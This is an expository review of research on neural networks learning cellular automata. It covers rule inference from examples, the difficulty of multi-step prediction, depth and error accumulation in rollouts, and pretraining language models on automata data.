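The table compares the share of correct rollouts on held-out rules when the grids show every necessary row and when they don't.

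| Network | All necessary rows shown | A row missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 25.8% | 5.3% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional network with filters across two grids | 99.7% | 98.8% |

The best network lost almost nothing, so training can teach a network an assumption that fills in missing entries. This takes more than being good at look-up. Guo and Liu built a transformer that stores each observed situation with its outcome. With one retrieval from this memory per prediction, it completed every rollout when the grids showed all the necessary rows, but only 71.5% when one row was missing. With four retrievals per prediction, it completed 99.5% of the rollouts with a missing row, probably because the network has to search for the situation itself and then, if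 it finds nothing, for its opposite.

The assumption holds for every rule in this test and for the rules the networks trained on. Outside such an experiment, a learner usually has to work out which family of rules it is dealing with.

### CellARC: five examples and a query

CellARC, Lžičař's benchmark, mixes families and gives the network only five examples per case. Each example shows a row and the row it leads to, and the network must predict the outcome for a sixth row. In about 95% of cases the outcome is one step away, and in the rest it is two or three. Rows have 5 to 21 cells, with a median of 11.

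Five rows of 11 cells contain only 55 neighbourhoods. Even if these were all different, they would cover only about a quarter of the 216 entries in the table of a rule with six states and radius 1. Missing entries are therefore normal in CellARC, and the number of states, the radius and the choice of rows determine how many are missing.

One test set resembles the 95,317 training cases, and the other is the deliberately harder one described earlier. In the first, the examples show about 37% of the neighbourhoods in the query row, and in the second about 20%. The scores from 2025 give the share of cells predicted correctly:

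| Method | Similar to training | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the states seen | 29.7% | 17.6% |
| Most common state in the examples | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| Look-up, with the most common state as a fallback | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Recurrent network | 51.0% | 27.9% |
| Convolutional network | 52.7% | 29.0% |
| Transformer, learned code for each rule | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| Transformer, examples in the input | 51.0% | 28.3% |
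| GPT-5, on 100 cases from each set | 62.3% | 48.1% |

All the networks trained on CellARC had about ten million weights. The best was a transformer that used a learned set of numbers, called a code, to represent each rule. This method also needs a code for every test rule, so it is not in-context learning with fixed weights. The recurrent and convolutional networks in the table used such codes too. When the transformer received the five examples in its input, it did barely better than a program that always answers with the most common state.

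The look-up scores are surprisingly low, only about two points above those from always answering with the most common state. Suppose look-up got every neighbourhood in the examples right, and the most common state was right as often for the other cells as it is overall. Look-up would then score about 69% on the first test set and 43% on the second, well above every network trained on CellARC. Its actual scores are lower either because the cells it can solve nearly always have the most common state as their answer, or because the program was weaker than it could have been. Beating it is therefore not strong evidence that a network has inferred a rule.

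The comparison with GPT-5 uses the version from August 2025, so it does not show what current language models can do. It also uses only 100 cases from each set. On those cases, the best transformer scored 61.2% on the ordinary set and 28.1% on the harder one, a few points away from its scores on the full sets. GPT-5's lead of 1.1 points on the ordinary cases so means little, but its lead of 20 points on the harder ones is too large to dismiss.

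Lžičař found that GPT-5's advantage over look-up on the ordinary cases came largely from threshold rules and linear rules. That would fit a model that recognises families of rules, but linear rules make up only 0.7% of CellARC, so a sample with the same mix would have contained about one linear rule.

CellARC also does not show which of its difficulty settings matters most. Across 199 test cases, the look-up program's accuracy correlated with coverage (0.41), lambda (−0.56) and cell entropy (−0.63). The harder test set differs from the other in all three and in its mix of families, so these correlations can't separate their effects.

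### Which answers the examples determine

In a 2026 revision of the benchmark, Lžičař distinguishes cells by whether the examples determine the answer. If the rule could be any table, the examples determine only the cells whose neighbourhoods appear in the examples, and no method can reliably predict the others.

Knowing the family can change that. Suppose a rule has three states and radius 1, and a learner knows that it is affine, which means linear with a constant added. If l, c and r are the left, centre and right cells, the next state is

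al + bc + dr + e,

reduced to its remainder after division by 3. Suppose the examples show that 000 leads to 1, 100 to 2, 010 to 0 and 001 to 2. The first gives e = 1, and the other three give a = 1, b = 2 and d = 1. For the pattern 212, which the examples do not contain, the formula gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the next state is 1. Four examples have determined all 27 entries.

The same examples rule out a totalistic rule, because 100 and 010 have the same sum but different outputs. They cannot confirm that the rule is affine, because exactly one affine rule would have fitted whatever outputs these four patterns had. A fifth example could show that the rule is not affine, but even several that fit the formula would leave many other tables possible. Confidence in applying the formula to 212 has to come from prior knowledge, such as experience with similar rules.

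Lžičař wrote exact solvers for affine rules and for single-step totalistic and threshold rules. Each solver checks whether all the rules in its family that fit the five examples agree on a cell. If they do, the family and the examples together determine the answer, even when look-up fails. A network's predictions on cells where look-up fails but the rules agree could therefore show that it has inferred something about the rule.

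The share of correct cells does not show this difference. A network can raise its score by guessing common states at cells that nobody could predict, or by copying outputs that the examples show. A network could also score 58% by solving 58% of cases and getting every cell wrong in the rest, or by getting 58% of the cells right in each case and solving none.

The revision therefore adds the share of queries in which the network predicts every cell correctly, and a balanced score that stops common states from dominating. It also reports accuracy on cells that do not end up in the resting state, and scores cells whose answers the evidence determines separately from the rest.

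On cells that look-up cannot solve but that can be determined once the rule's family is known, the exact solvers succeeded using only the five examples. Small networks given the same examples as input scored far below the solvers, so missing evidence does not explain their failures. Lžičař also combined a small learned model, which proposes a family, with an exact program that checks the proposal against the examples. This combination closed the gap to the exact solver on newly generated affine cases, but only part of it on totalistic and threshold rules and on test sets with an equal mix of families.

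## Why is predicting many steps ahead harder than predicting one?

A network can predict a distant row of an automaton in two ways. In a rollout, it predicts one row at a time and uses each predicted row as its next input. In direct prediction, it outputs the row t steps later without producing the rows in between. Rollouts can be nearly perfect even on held-out rules, as Kazemian and colleagues showed with two-layer transformers. Direct prediction usually becomes much less accurate after the first step or two.

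### How the dependence grows

The number of patterns that the 2rt + 1 cells affecting a cell t steps later can form grows exponentially with t, while a history of fixed length contains slightly fewer examples at each further distance. For Burtsev's inputs of ten 20-cell rows under two-state, radius-2 rules, the numbers are:

| Steps ahead | Cells that matter | Possible patterns | Examples in the ten rows |
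|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 | 180 |
| 2 | 9 | 512 | 160 |
| 3 | 13 | 8,192 | 140 |
| 4 | 17 | 131,072 | 120 |

A network can predict one step ahead by looking up a matching example earlier in the history. The history will rarely contain a match for a prediction four steps ahead, so the network has to work out the 32 entries of the rule table and apply them four times in succession.

### Rules with and without shortcuts

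Some rules allow a much shorter calculation than simulating every step. After 2^m steps of Rule 90, each cell is the XOR of the two starting cells 2^m places to its left and right. Any other number of steps can be split into powers of two. For example, 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so six rounds of XOR can replace 1,000 steps. After those 1,000 steps, each cell depends on only 64 of the 2,001 starting cells within reach.

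Rule 30 has no such known shortcut. When the automaton starts from a single 1, the successive states of the middle cell form its centre column. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram asked whether computing the nth cell of this column takes at least on the order of n operations. Running the automaton takes about n² cell updates, far more than the proposed minimum.

Two papers from September 2026 studied the column but did not answer this question. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column in Rule 30 ever becomes constant if the starting row has a finite number of ones, and at least one. Under Rule 90, a row with a 1 on each side of the centre and zeros elsewhere keeps its centre at 0 for ever. The proof does not exclude longer repeating cycles in Rule 30. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and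 135* (2026) showed that a machine that reads the binary digits of t, starting with the last, and outputs the centre cell at step t would need at least 8,191 internal states. Two states are enough to tell whether t has an odd number of ones in binary. This bound excludes only very simple shortcuts.

A stronger result for Rule 110 depends on an assumption about two classes of problems, P and NC. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of operations that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC contains those that a reasonable number of parallel processors can solve far faster, in a time that grows like a power of the logarithm of that length. A problem in P is P-complete if one can translate every other problem in P into it. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains that a fast parallel method for any P-complete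 problem would give one for every problem in P, which would make P and NC equal. Most researchers believe that P and NC are different.

*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete if the input includes one mark for every step. The proof uses starting rows whose patterns imitate a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Cook (2009) recounts in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that this imitation at first seemed to take exponential time, until Neary and Woods showed that polynomial time is enough. With an exponential delay, the construction would not have shown that predicting Rule 110 is as hard as every problem in P.

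Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method predicts its outcome much faster than running it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes Rule 110 in these terms and concludes that a computer has to simulate each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". P-completeness supports a weaker claim, because it concerns the hardest starting rows, not typical ones, and leaves room for modest savings. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) reduce the time for n steps of any one-dimensional automaton from the order of n² to n²/log n. They build a table that covers several steps at once, but it grows so fast that the number of steps can increase only with the logarithm of n. Some features of Rule 110 are also easy to predict. For example, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*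 gives a sequence of cells that can appear only in the first 12 steps.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer with four layers performs four rounds of computation, whether it has to predict one step or a thousand. *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026) relates this to Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 theorem about transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit of constant depth can simulate any such transformer, using gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

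These circuits solve only problems in NC, so if P and NC differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can predict Rule 110 for every starting row and every number of steps t. A network that applies the same step repeatedly avoids this limit because it performs more rounds of computation as t increases.

One transformer block can compute any elementary rule, so a stack of t blocks can compute t steps. Most experiments predict only a few steps ahead, so weights that predict correctly exist if the network has enough layers, though training may not find them. The theorem therefore does not explain why a network fails at two or three steps on a row of 20 cells.

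### Skipping rows under held-out rules

Burtsev's four-layer transformers predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly under held-out rules. Accuracy fell to 80% when they had to skip one row, and below 75% when they had to skip two or three. Burtsev then changed what the networks received or had to output:

| Training | Skipping one row | Skipping two or three rows |
|---|---|---|
| Output only the target row | 80% | under 75% |
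| Output the skipped rows too | 95% | about 75% |
| Output the rule table too | 91% | about 85% |
| Receive the rule table as input | nearly 100% | about 75% |

A network given the rule table doesn't have to infer the rule, but its accuracy still fell to about 75% when it had to skip two rows. The difficulty at that distance must therefore come largely from applying the rule repeatedly. Outputting the skipped rows gives the network places to store intermediate results, but it still produces all the rows at once, rather than one at a time as in a rollout.

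Adding layers helped these networks predict more steps ahead. When they had to output every row, they needed two layers to predict one step accurately, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four.

*Exploring model depth and data complexity through the lens of cellular automata* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) found that deeper networks did consistently better on elementary automata than shallower networks with the same number of weights, so the advantage of depth was not just due to having more weights. The more complex rules needed more depth.

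Rodkin and colleagues used the same kind of data as Burtsev but scored more strictly, counting a predicted row as correct only if all 20 cells were right. A four-layer transformer correctly predicted 95% of rows one step ahead, 40% two steps ahead and under 25% three or four steps ahead. Widening the network helped little. Adding layers improved three-step predictions up to about 12 layers, but four-step predictions remained poor even with 16.

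It is therefore unlikely that the 16-layer networks simply had too few layers, since Burtsev's networks predicted four steps ahead with ten. Those networks had a training target for every intermediate row, and each position could use information from the whole sequence. In the transformers that Rodkin and colleagues used, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the calculation for one cell can't use intermediate results from positions further right. This may make it harder to compute several steps internally.

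The two studies also disagree about which extra information helps. Rodkin and colleagues found no benefit from making a plain transformer output the skipped rows. According to the 2025 preprint of *Beyond Memorization*, receiving the rule helped only with one-step predictions, and having to output the rule did not improve longer ones. Rodkin and colleagues used the same rule family and row length as Burtsev, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the networks, training or scoring.

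### Repeated layers, memory and written steps

Rodkin and colleagues tried several ways to get more computation out of four layers:

| Network or training method | Furthest step it predicted well |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1 |
| Two recurrent networks, LSTM and Mamba | 1 |
| Transformer that can repeat its layers | 2 |
| Transformer with a memory it passes along the sequence | 2 |
| Transformer that writes intermediate text, trained by reward | 3 |
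| Transformer trained to write out every intermediate row | 4, the furthest tested |

The transformer that repeats its layers uses adaptive computation time, which lets it learn when to stop, after at most four repetitions. The memory transformer reads the history in pairs of successive rows and carries information from one pair to the next. Rodkin and colleagues suggest that this forces it to store the rule separately from the current row, but they did not test this explanation. LSTM and Mamba also carry information along the sequence, yet they failed to predict more than one step ahead, so recurrence alone is not enough. It also matters whether the repeated operation corresponds to a step of the automaton.

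Writing out the intermediate steps helped most. Transformers trained to write every intermediate row got more than 90% of target rows completely right at all four distances. This turns direct prediction into a rollout, since each written row becomes input for the next and the network runs all its layers again for every cell it writes. Training this way requires the correct intermediate rows. The transformer trained by reward did not need them. It could write any text before answering, and the reward depended on the share of correct symbols in the final answer.

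Rodkin and colleagues also presented automata to language models as a game in which people around a table raise or lower their hands. With seven players and radius 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) predicted about 72% of rounds correctly one step ahead and 69% four steps ahead. Its true accuracy was probably higher, because another model extracted its answers and did so correctly only about 80% of the time. The small decline suggests that once Gemini had found a rule, it could easily apply it a few more times, as expected of a model that can write out its reasoning. With 20 players and radius 2, none of the models tested reached 10% accuracy. These results do not show what language models of late 2026 can do.

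### Keeping a long rollout exact

A network that repeats one step can run for any number of steps, but small errors can then build up. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) studied this with transformers that apply the same block once for each step of Rule 30. The networks received a row of 64 cells and were trained to predict the row 1 to 12 steps ahead, with only that final row as a target. Kavuncu and Hafez then ran them for 60 steps, using five random seeds for each design.

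Between steps, these networks pass on a set of internal numbers, x, instead of a finished row. In the plain version, the block computes a change Δ(x) and adds it, so the next state is x + Δ(x). If Δ does not respond to some small error in x, that error carries over at full size. Another version keeps only 90% of the old state:

next state = 0.9x + Δ(x).

An error that the block ignores now shrinks to 35% of its size after ten steps. This change adds no weights, but it had a large effect:

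| Network | Rows completely right at step 60 | Last step with at least 95% of rows right | Steps to halve a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 18–31 | 39 |
| Plain, with the starting row added at every step | 0% | 19–25 | 32 |
| Keeps 90% of its state | 99.6% | 60 | 6 |
| LSTM-UT, with a separate gated memory | 99.7% | 60 | 4 |

All of these networks learned the 12 training distances, so a test within that range would not have revealed the difference. Six designs with some form of decay reached step 60 with every seed, and in 29 of those 30 runs more than half the rows were still right at step 1,000. But when Kavuncu and Hafez added decay to a network that also used a gate to control the size of each update, only two of five runs reached step 60.

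Giving the network access to more of its past states did not help either. A transformer that could attend to all its earlier internal states learned the training distances in only one of five runs, and it worked for at most three steps beyond them. When it could attend only to the most recent state, it learned the training distances in every run and worked for four to eight steps beyond them. An automaton's next row depends only on the current one, so a growing memory adds information the network must learn to ignore.

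In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Zichao Wei removes small errors by rounding each cell's output to the most likely discrete state before the next step. Wei's convolutional network updates each cell using only nearby cells, with the same weights everywhere and at every step. Wei trains the network on single steps without rounding, which avoids the difficulty Gray had when training through rounded rollouts.

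One of Wei's tasks is to compute the parity of all the bits up to each position in a row. After training on 16-bit rows, the network made no errors in tests on rows of up to a million bits, although only one row of that length was tested. Information moves one cell per step, so a row of a million bits took 1,000,001 steps.

The network stops when another step would change nothing, so in binary addition, also learned at length 16, the number of steps depended on how far the carries travelled. Adding two random million-bit numbers took 22 steps, because carries in random sums rarely travel far. Adding 1 to a row of a million ones took 1,000,001 steps, because the carry had to cross the whole row. Parity and addition don't strictly require so many steps, since constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both at any length. Wei's network instead learns a local procedure that works at every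 length.

For Rule 110, the network trained on rows of 32 cells and predicted the next row perfectly for rows of up to 1,000 cells. Wei tested only single steps, but a local network that rounds its output and is right for every neighbourhood also cannot make an error when its predictions are fed back in as input.

Wei supplied the correct local steps for training in all three tasks, so the experiments show that a network can learn a known local procedure and apply it to very long inputs, but not that it can discover one. Wei also did not compare the network with a version that does not round. Wei's project page from April 2026 describes a different version, which keeps values between 0 and 1 and trains over a varying number of steps, so it is unclear how much the rounding contributes.

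### Telling the causes of failure apart

A wrong prediction many steps ahead can come from errors that accumulate, too little depth, or a rule that the network never learned. The score for the distant row alone cannot distinguish them. Three measurements together usually can:

| Cause | One step from a true row | Rollout | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors | Nearly always right | Gets worse with each step | May be right |
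| Too little depth | Right | Right | Wrong, but improves with more layers |
| Rule not learned | Wrong for particular patterns | Wrong once those patterns matter | Wrong |

All four of Burtsev's training methods worked better in rollouts of two to four steps than in direct prediction over the same distances. The networks could therefore apply the rules one step at a time better than they could apply them repeatedly within a single pass. This result and the improvement with more layers both suggest that too little depth limits direct prediction. If extra layers do not help, as with the four-step predictions of Rodkin and colleagues, the network may have enough depth but fail to learn to use it.

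Average one-step accuracy can hide a wrong rule. A network that had learned Rule 111 instead of Rule 110 would make all its errors on the pattern 000. If that pattern were rare in the test rows, the network would be almost perfect after one step but fail in a long rollout. A network that made occasional random errors could produce the same results. Counting one-step errors separately for each neighbourhood pattern distinguishes the two cases.

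Comparing a rollout only with the true rows can also make a correctly learned rule look wrong. Under Rule 30, flipping a cell's left neighbour always flips the cell's next value. If a row contains errors, the cell just to the right of the rightmost error will therefore be wrong in the next row. On an infinite row, the rollout never matches the true rows again, even if the network applies the rule perfectly from then on.

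Kavuncu and Hafez avoid this problem by applying Rule 30 to the network's own previous row and comparing the result with the network's next row. They disturbed the internal state at step 6, strongly enough to cause errors in later rows. In the six designs whose decay worked reliably, 52% to 94% of the runs with errors were soon applying Rule 30 correctly again, though to the wrong row. In the designs without decay or a separate memory, at most 10% did so. Their internal states had drifted so far that the networks no longer applied the rule they had learned.

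## What do results on cellular automata say about learning from real data?

A result on automata can refute a claim that some kind of network cannot do something, because one counterexample is enough. Kazemian and colleagues showed that transformers can predict unfamiliar local rules without built-in locality, and Gray's experiment refuted a strict version of the view that transformers only interpolate. Weaker claims could still be true. For example, transformers might learn locality slowly or unreliably from photographs.

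Experiments on automata can also suggest mechanisms to look for in other models. For example, Kazemian and colleagues found a gathering step in their transformers, and researchers could now look for the same step in models that process tables or images.

Results on cellular automata cannot by themselves predict how well a network will do on real data. Findings about one automaton often fail on another. Giving Guo and Liu's transformer separate row and column positions let it solve the Game of Life, but this helped less reliably when the rules varied. Extending a finding to text or images requires evidence that those data share the property that produced it. A general resemblance to physics is not enough, because physical principles did not fully explain which automata networks could learn.

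The most direct evidence of a link comes from experiments that train a network on automata first and on something else afterwards.

### From elementary rules to chess

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each of a selection of elementary rules. Each example was a window of 60 successive rows, 100 cells wide, and the network had to predict upcoming rows. They then froze the network and trained only new input and output layers on three other tasks. Two were to continue a sequence of grids in which coloured shapes changed in a regular way, and the third was to predict the next move in chess games between strong players.

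Most networks eventually mastered the shape tasks, so Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly each reached 80% accuracy. Networks trained on rules from Wolfram's classes 3 and 4 were faster on average than those trained on classes 1 and 2, and those trained on class 4 did best at chess. But networks trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, did worse on chess and on the harder shape task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too random to predict, and conclude that the best training data are complex but not too chaotic.

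That explanation doesn't fit the rules well, since each row fully determines the next. But Rules 105 and 150 are parity rules, which gradient descent often learns slowly. They were probably even harder to learn here because each row entered the network as one list of 100 numbers, with no weights shared between cells. The networks may have learned little from these rules and so had little to transfer. Class 4 is also a small sample, since the usual classification puts only four of the 88 groups of equivalent rules in it.

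Networks trained on more complex rules attended more to the ten most recent rows, with a correlation of 0.66, although the next step depends only on the latest row. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that these networks learned a more sophisticated solution, which then helped with other tasks. A more ordinary explanation may be that earlier rows contain clues about cells missing from the input. The windows came from wider rows, so each of the two edge cells depends on a neighbour outside the window.

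The benefit of such training may not depend on automata. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through neural networks with random weights and trained transformers on the output. Computation can add structure to a random string, such as recurring sequences, although it can't add information. Without further training, the transformers predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger transformers did better. On some datasets they also beat a model that predicts each character by counting what followed the same few characters earlier in the sequence. Fine-tuning the transformers on real data then converged faster and generalised better than training from scratch. Bloem argues that most data produced by computation shares some patterns, whatever the computation.

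### Automata before text

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on language models with up to three billion weights. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network replaces the rule table. Here the network took a 3-by-3 block of cells on a 12-by-12 torus as input and set the centre cell to one of ten states, with very slight randomness. Its weights were random and stayed fixed, so each new set gave a new rule. The researchers kept only histories that were still more than half their original size after compression with gzip.

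Each 2-by-2 block of cells became one token, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. A grid took up 38 tokens, including its two markers, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens contained about 27 grids. Every sequence had its own rule, which the model had to infer from the earlier grids. The first stage used 164 million tokens, or about 160,000 rules at 1,024 tokens per rule.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the layers that read and write tokens, kept all the other weights and trained the model on ordinary text, mathematics or program code. They compared it with models trained without the first stage and with models first trained on strings of correctly nested brackets, general web text from the C4 collection or educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. All the first stages used the same number of tokens.

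The table gives the results for models with 1.6 billion weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Main training data | No first stage | Automata | Brackets | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 | 14.66 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 | 8.16 |
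| CodeParrot (program code) | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

On web pages and mathematics, training on automata first lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, far more than the variation between training runs. Models that started with automata also needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach an ordinary model's final perplexity, counting the automata tokens. On code, starting with brackets worked almost as well as starting with automata, probably because code contains many nested brackets.

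A first stage of text did not help on web pages, which is less surprising given that it added less than 2% more of much the same material to the nine billion tokens of main training. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of text and let the model keep its token layers. Training first on automata still gave a perplexity about 5% lower than training first on FineWeb-Edu. The researchers suggest that a model learns shallow patterns from text at first, while each automaton makes it infer and apply a new rule. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

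The gains on reasoning tests were smaller or harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Scores on a programming test did not improve significantly. On BigBench-Lite, a mix of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts, but with a single attempt it was 15.0%, compared with 15.4% without automata. A model that gave more varied answers could produce this pattern without reasoning any better.

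### What the automata taught the models

To find out which weights were responsible for the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of them to random values between the two stages. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most. Resetting the other layers improved performance on web pages and made little difference on code. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model uses, so this fits the idea that the models had learned a general method for finding relevant examples.

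A search for one part of that method, the matching step of an induction head, gave similar evidence. A model trained on automata had 22 times as many attention heads that found an earlier occurrence of the current token as a model with random weights did. But the model with random weights had no chance to learn this step, and models also learn it from text. A comparison with models trained on an equal amount of text would show whether models learn it better from automata.

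The most useful level of complexity differed by domain. The best automata for web pages were those whose output gzip compressed to more than 50% of its original size, while the best for code compressed to 30–40%. This roughly matches the target data, since web pages compress to 60–70% and code to 32%. Lee and colleagues propose matching the complexity of the automata to that of the target data. This rule of thumb is plausible, but two kinds of data are very little evidence for it.

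Greater complexity did not always help, even for web pages. Automata with more states tend to be less compressible, but with 10 or 15 states the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount of training, whereas with two states it kept growing.

### A smaller test with a different outcome

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar experiment with less data and a much smaller network, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The network's main training data were equal parts English, Dutch and Chinese. For the first stage, the researchers tried one-dimensional automata with 16 or 256 states, artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences, random numbers and English Wikipedia.

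Among the non-language data, music, grammars and the 16-state automata reduced the loss on text most clearly. In the best cases, the network needed about 60% of the usual number of tokens, counting those from the first stage. The 256-state automata gave an early advantage that had disappeared by 220 million tokens. A radius-1 rule with 256 states has 16.8 million table entries, so any one sequence covers only a tiny part of the table. Unless the table has a simpler description, most of the rest of the sequence will look random.

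Even training on random numbers helped slightly. Random numbers contain no structure to transfer, so part of the benefit must come from changes that any training makes to the weights. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that a first round of training on random answers sped up learning parity.

Lower loss did not lead to clearly better language skills. On tests of grammar, reading and knowledge, the 16-state automata raised scores by an estimated 0.4 percentage points without further training and by 0.7 points after fine-tuning. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. English Wikipedia raised the scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points, respectively, and reduced the loss far more than any of the symbolic data did.

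Veitsman and colleagues therefore found real text to be the best first stage, whereas Lee and colleagues found it nearly useless. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- When the main training data are scarce, additional text is worth more.
- Lee and colleagues gave every first stage the same number of tokens. Veitsman and colleagues stopped each one when it no longer improved, so some kinds of data may have had longer training than others.
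- Veitsman and colleagues used about 1,820 automaton rules, each with several starting rows. A network can memorise some of those rules, which is hardly possible when every sequence has a new one.

Both studies found that training on automata can help a language model learn to predict text sooner, but neither shows a large, consistent improvement in what the model can do afterwards.

### Structure that a limited learner can extract

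Gzip cannot tell a complicated pattern from a random one, because both are hard to compress. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure that separates them. Imagine describing a dataset X to someone in two parts, first a program P that predicts the data, then whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

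where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data, and E is the average over possible datasets. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data. The second term, the part that remains unpredictable, is the time-bounded entropy.

Random bits have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than the very short one that gives every bit a probability of one half. A repeating 01 sequence also has almost none, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Data has high epiplexity only if a long program predicts it better than shorter ones do, by enough to make up for the extra length.

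Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers use neural networks and estimate how much a network learns in training. The simpler of their two methods subtracts the final loss from the loss on each new batch and adds up the differences. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per token to 0.2 bits over ten million tokens. The average difference is 0.4 bits, so the estimate is four million bits. If the loss never falls, or reaches its final value almost immediately, the estimate is close to zero. The other method trains a second network on data that the first one generates. It is slower but gives an actual description of the second network, and the researchers used it for most of their measurements.

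One study compared three elementary rules on rows of 64 cells. The network received a row and had to predict the row 48 steps later without predicting the rows in between.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Soon reaches its final value |
| 30 | High | Low | Hardly falls |
| 54 | Medium | High | Falls slowly for a long time |

Rule 15 turns each cell into the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps, every cell therefore equals the one that was 48 places to its left, which is easy to learn. Under Rule 30, the network found nothing it could use. Rule 54 belongs to class 4, and its patterns contain some regularities that a network can find without simulating every step. (An appendix describes Rule 54 as "proven to be Turing-complete", meaning that it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row. The known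 proof is for Rule 110.)

These values depend on the task and the available computing power as well as on the rule. One step of Rule 30 is easy to predict, so a network trained to predict only one step would find little randomness in it. The researchers also had networks predict 64 steps of Rule 54, either directly or by writing out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as power increased. Above a certain point, writing out the rows suddenly gave a much shorter description, and epiplexity dropped. This is probably because a network with enough power can simulate the rule, which takes only a short program, while a weaker network has to learn many separate regularities. These may include how moving structures collide, but the experiment did not look for such regularities inside the network.

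Epiplexity could explain the advantage of class 4 rules that Zhang and colleagues reported, since a network that extracts more structure has more to reuse. But it does not indicate whether that structure will be useful. In a chess experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, networks extracted more structure when each game's final position came before its moves than when it came after them. The networks given the position first did better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at chess puzzles.

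Epiplexity can also be measured on real data. In samples of five billion tokens, web text had the most, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable pixel detail. The ranking is consistent with the experience that training on text transfers more widely than training on images, but many other differences between text and images could contribute to that gap.

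### A parallel from language

*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) reports that languages with higher m-local entropy were harder for transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to learn. M-local entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol once the m − 1 symbols before it are known. The networks were trained on altered versions of natural text and on artificial languages from probabilistic finite-state automata, which are machines that move at random between a few internal states and write symbols as they go, and are not cellular automata. The relation between m-local entropy and difficulty resembles the role of lower-order signals in cellular automata.

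So and colleagues had likewise found that transformers learn an automaton's rule sooner when a few cells already reveal something about the output. However, the two measures differ in which positions they use. In a random sequence of zeros and ones where each symbol repeats the one five places earlier, the previous symbol does not help predict the next, so the 2-local entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. The 6-local entropy is 0 because it takes all five preceding symbols into account. A measure like G1, which can use any single position, would register a perfect signal. The result for language therefore concerns nearby information, while the automaton measure concerns the number of cells a learner must combine.

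The two findings together are better evidence for a general tendency than either alone, because their data and tasks have so little in common. They still do not show how much harder a particular text will be.

### What automata leave out

Most automaton experiments have no noise, but Kazemian and colleagues add some by using random rules. An experimenter could also run the automaton without errors and corrupt the rows that the network sees, which is closer to what a faulty instrument does. In both cases, the experimenter knows how much of the loss is unavoidable.

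Real data also depend on variables that nobody recorded. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports an experiment in which networks had to predict the result of four steps of Rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. If h cells are hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and even a perfect predictor loses h bits. The networks reached this limit, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h. One would expect this if they tried every combination of values for the hidden cells and discarded those that contradicted the part of the result they had already seen.

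Cellular automata have some of the long-range dependence found in text. When a grid is flattened into a sequence, a cell's neighbours can be dozens of places back. But these distances are fixed for each cell, whereas the distance between a pronoun and the name it refers to varies from sentence to sentence. An automaton can imitate this variation if some cells contain a number n, up to a fixed maximum, and copy the state of the cell n places away.

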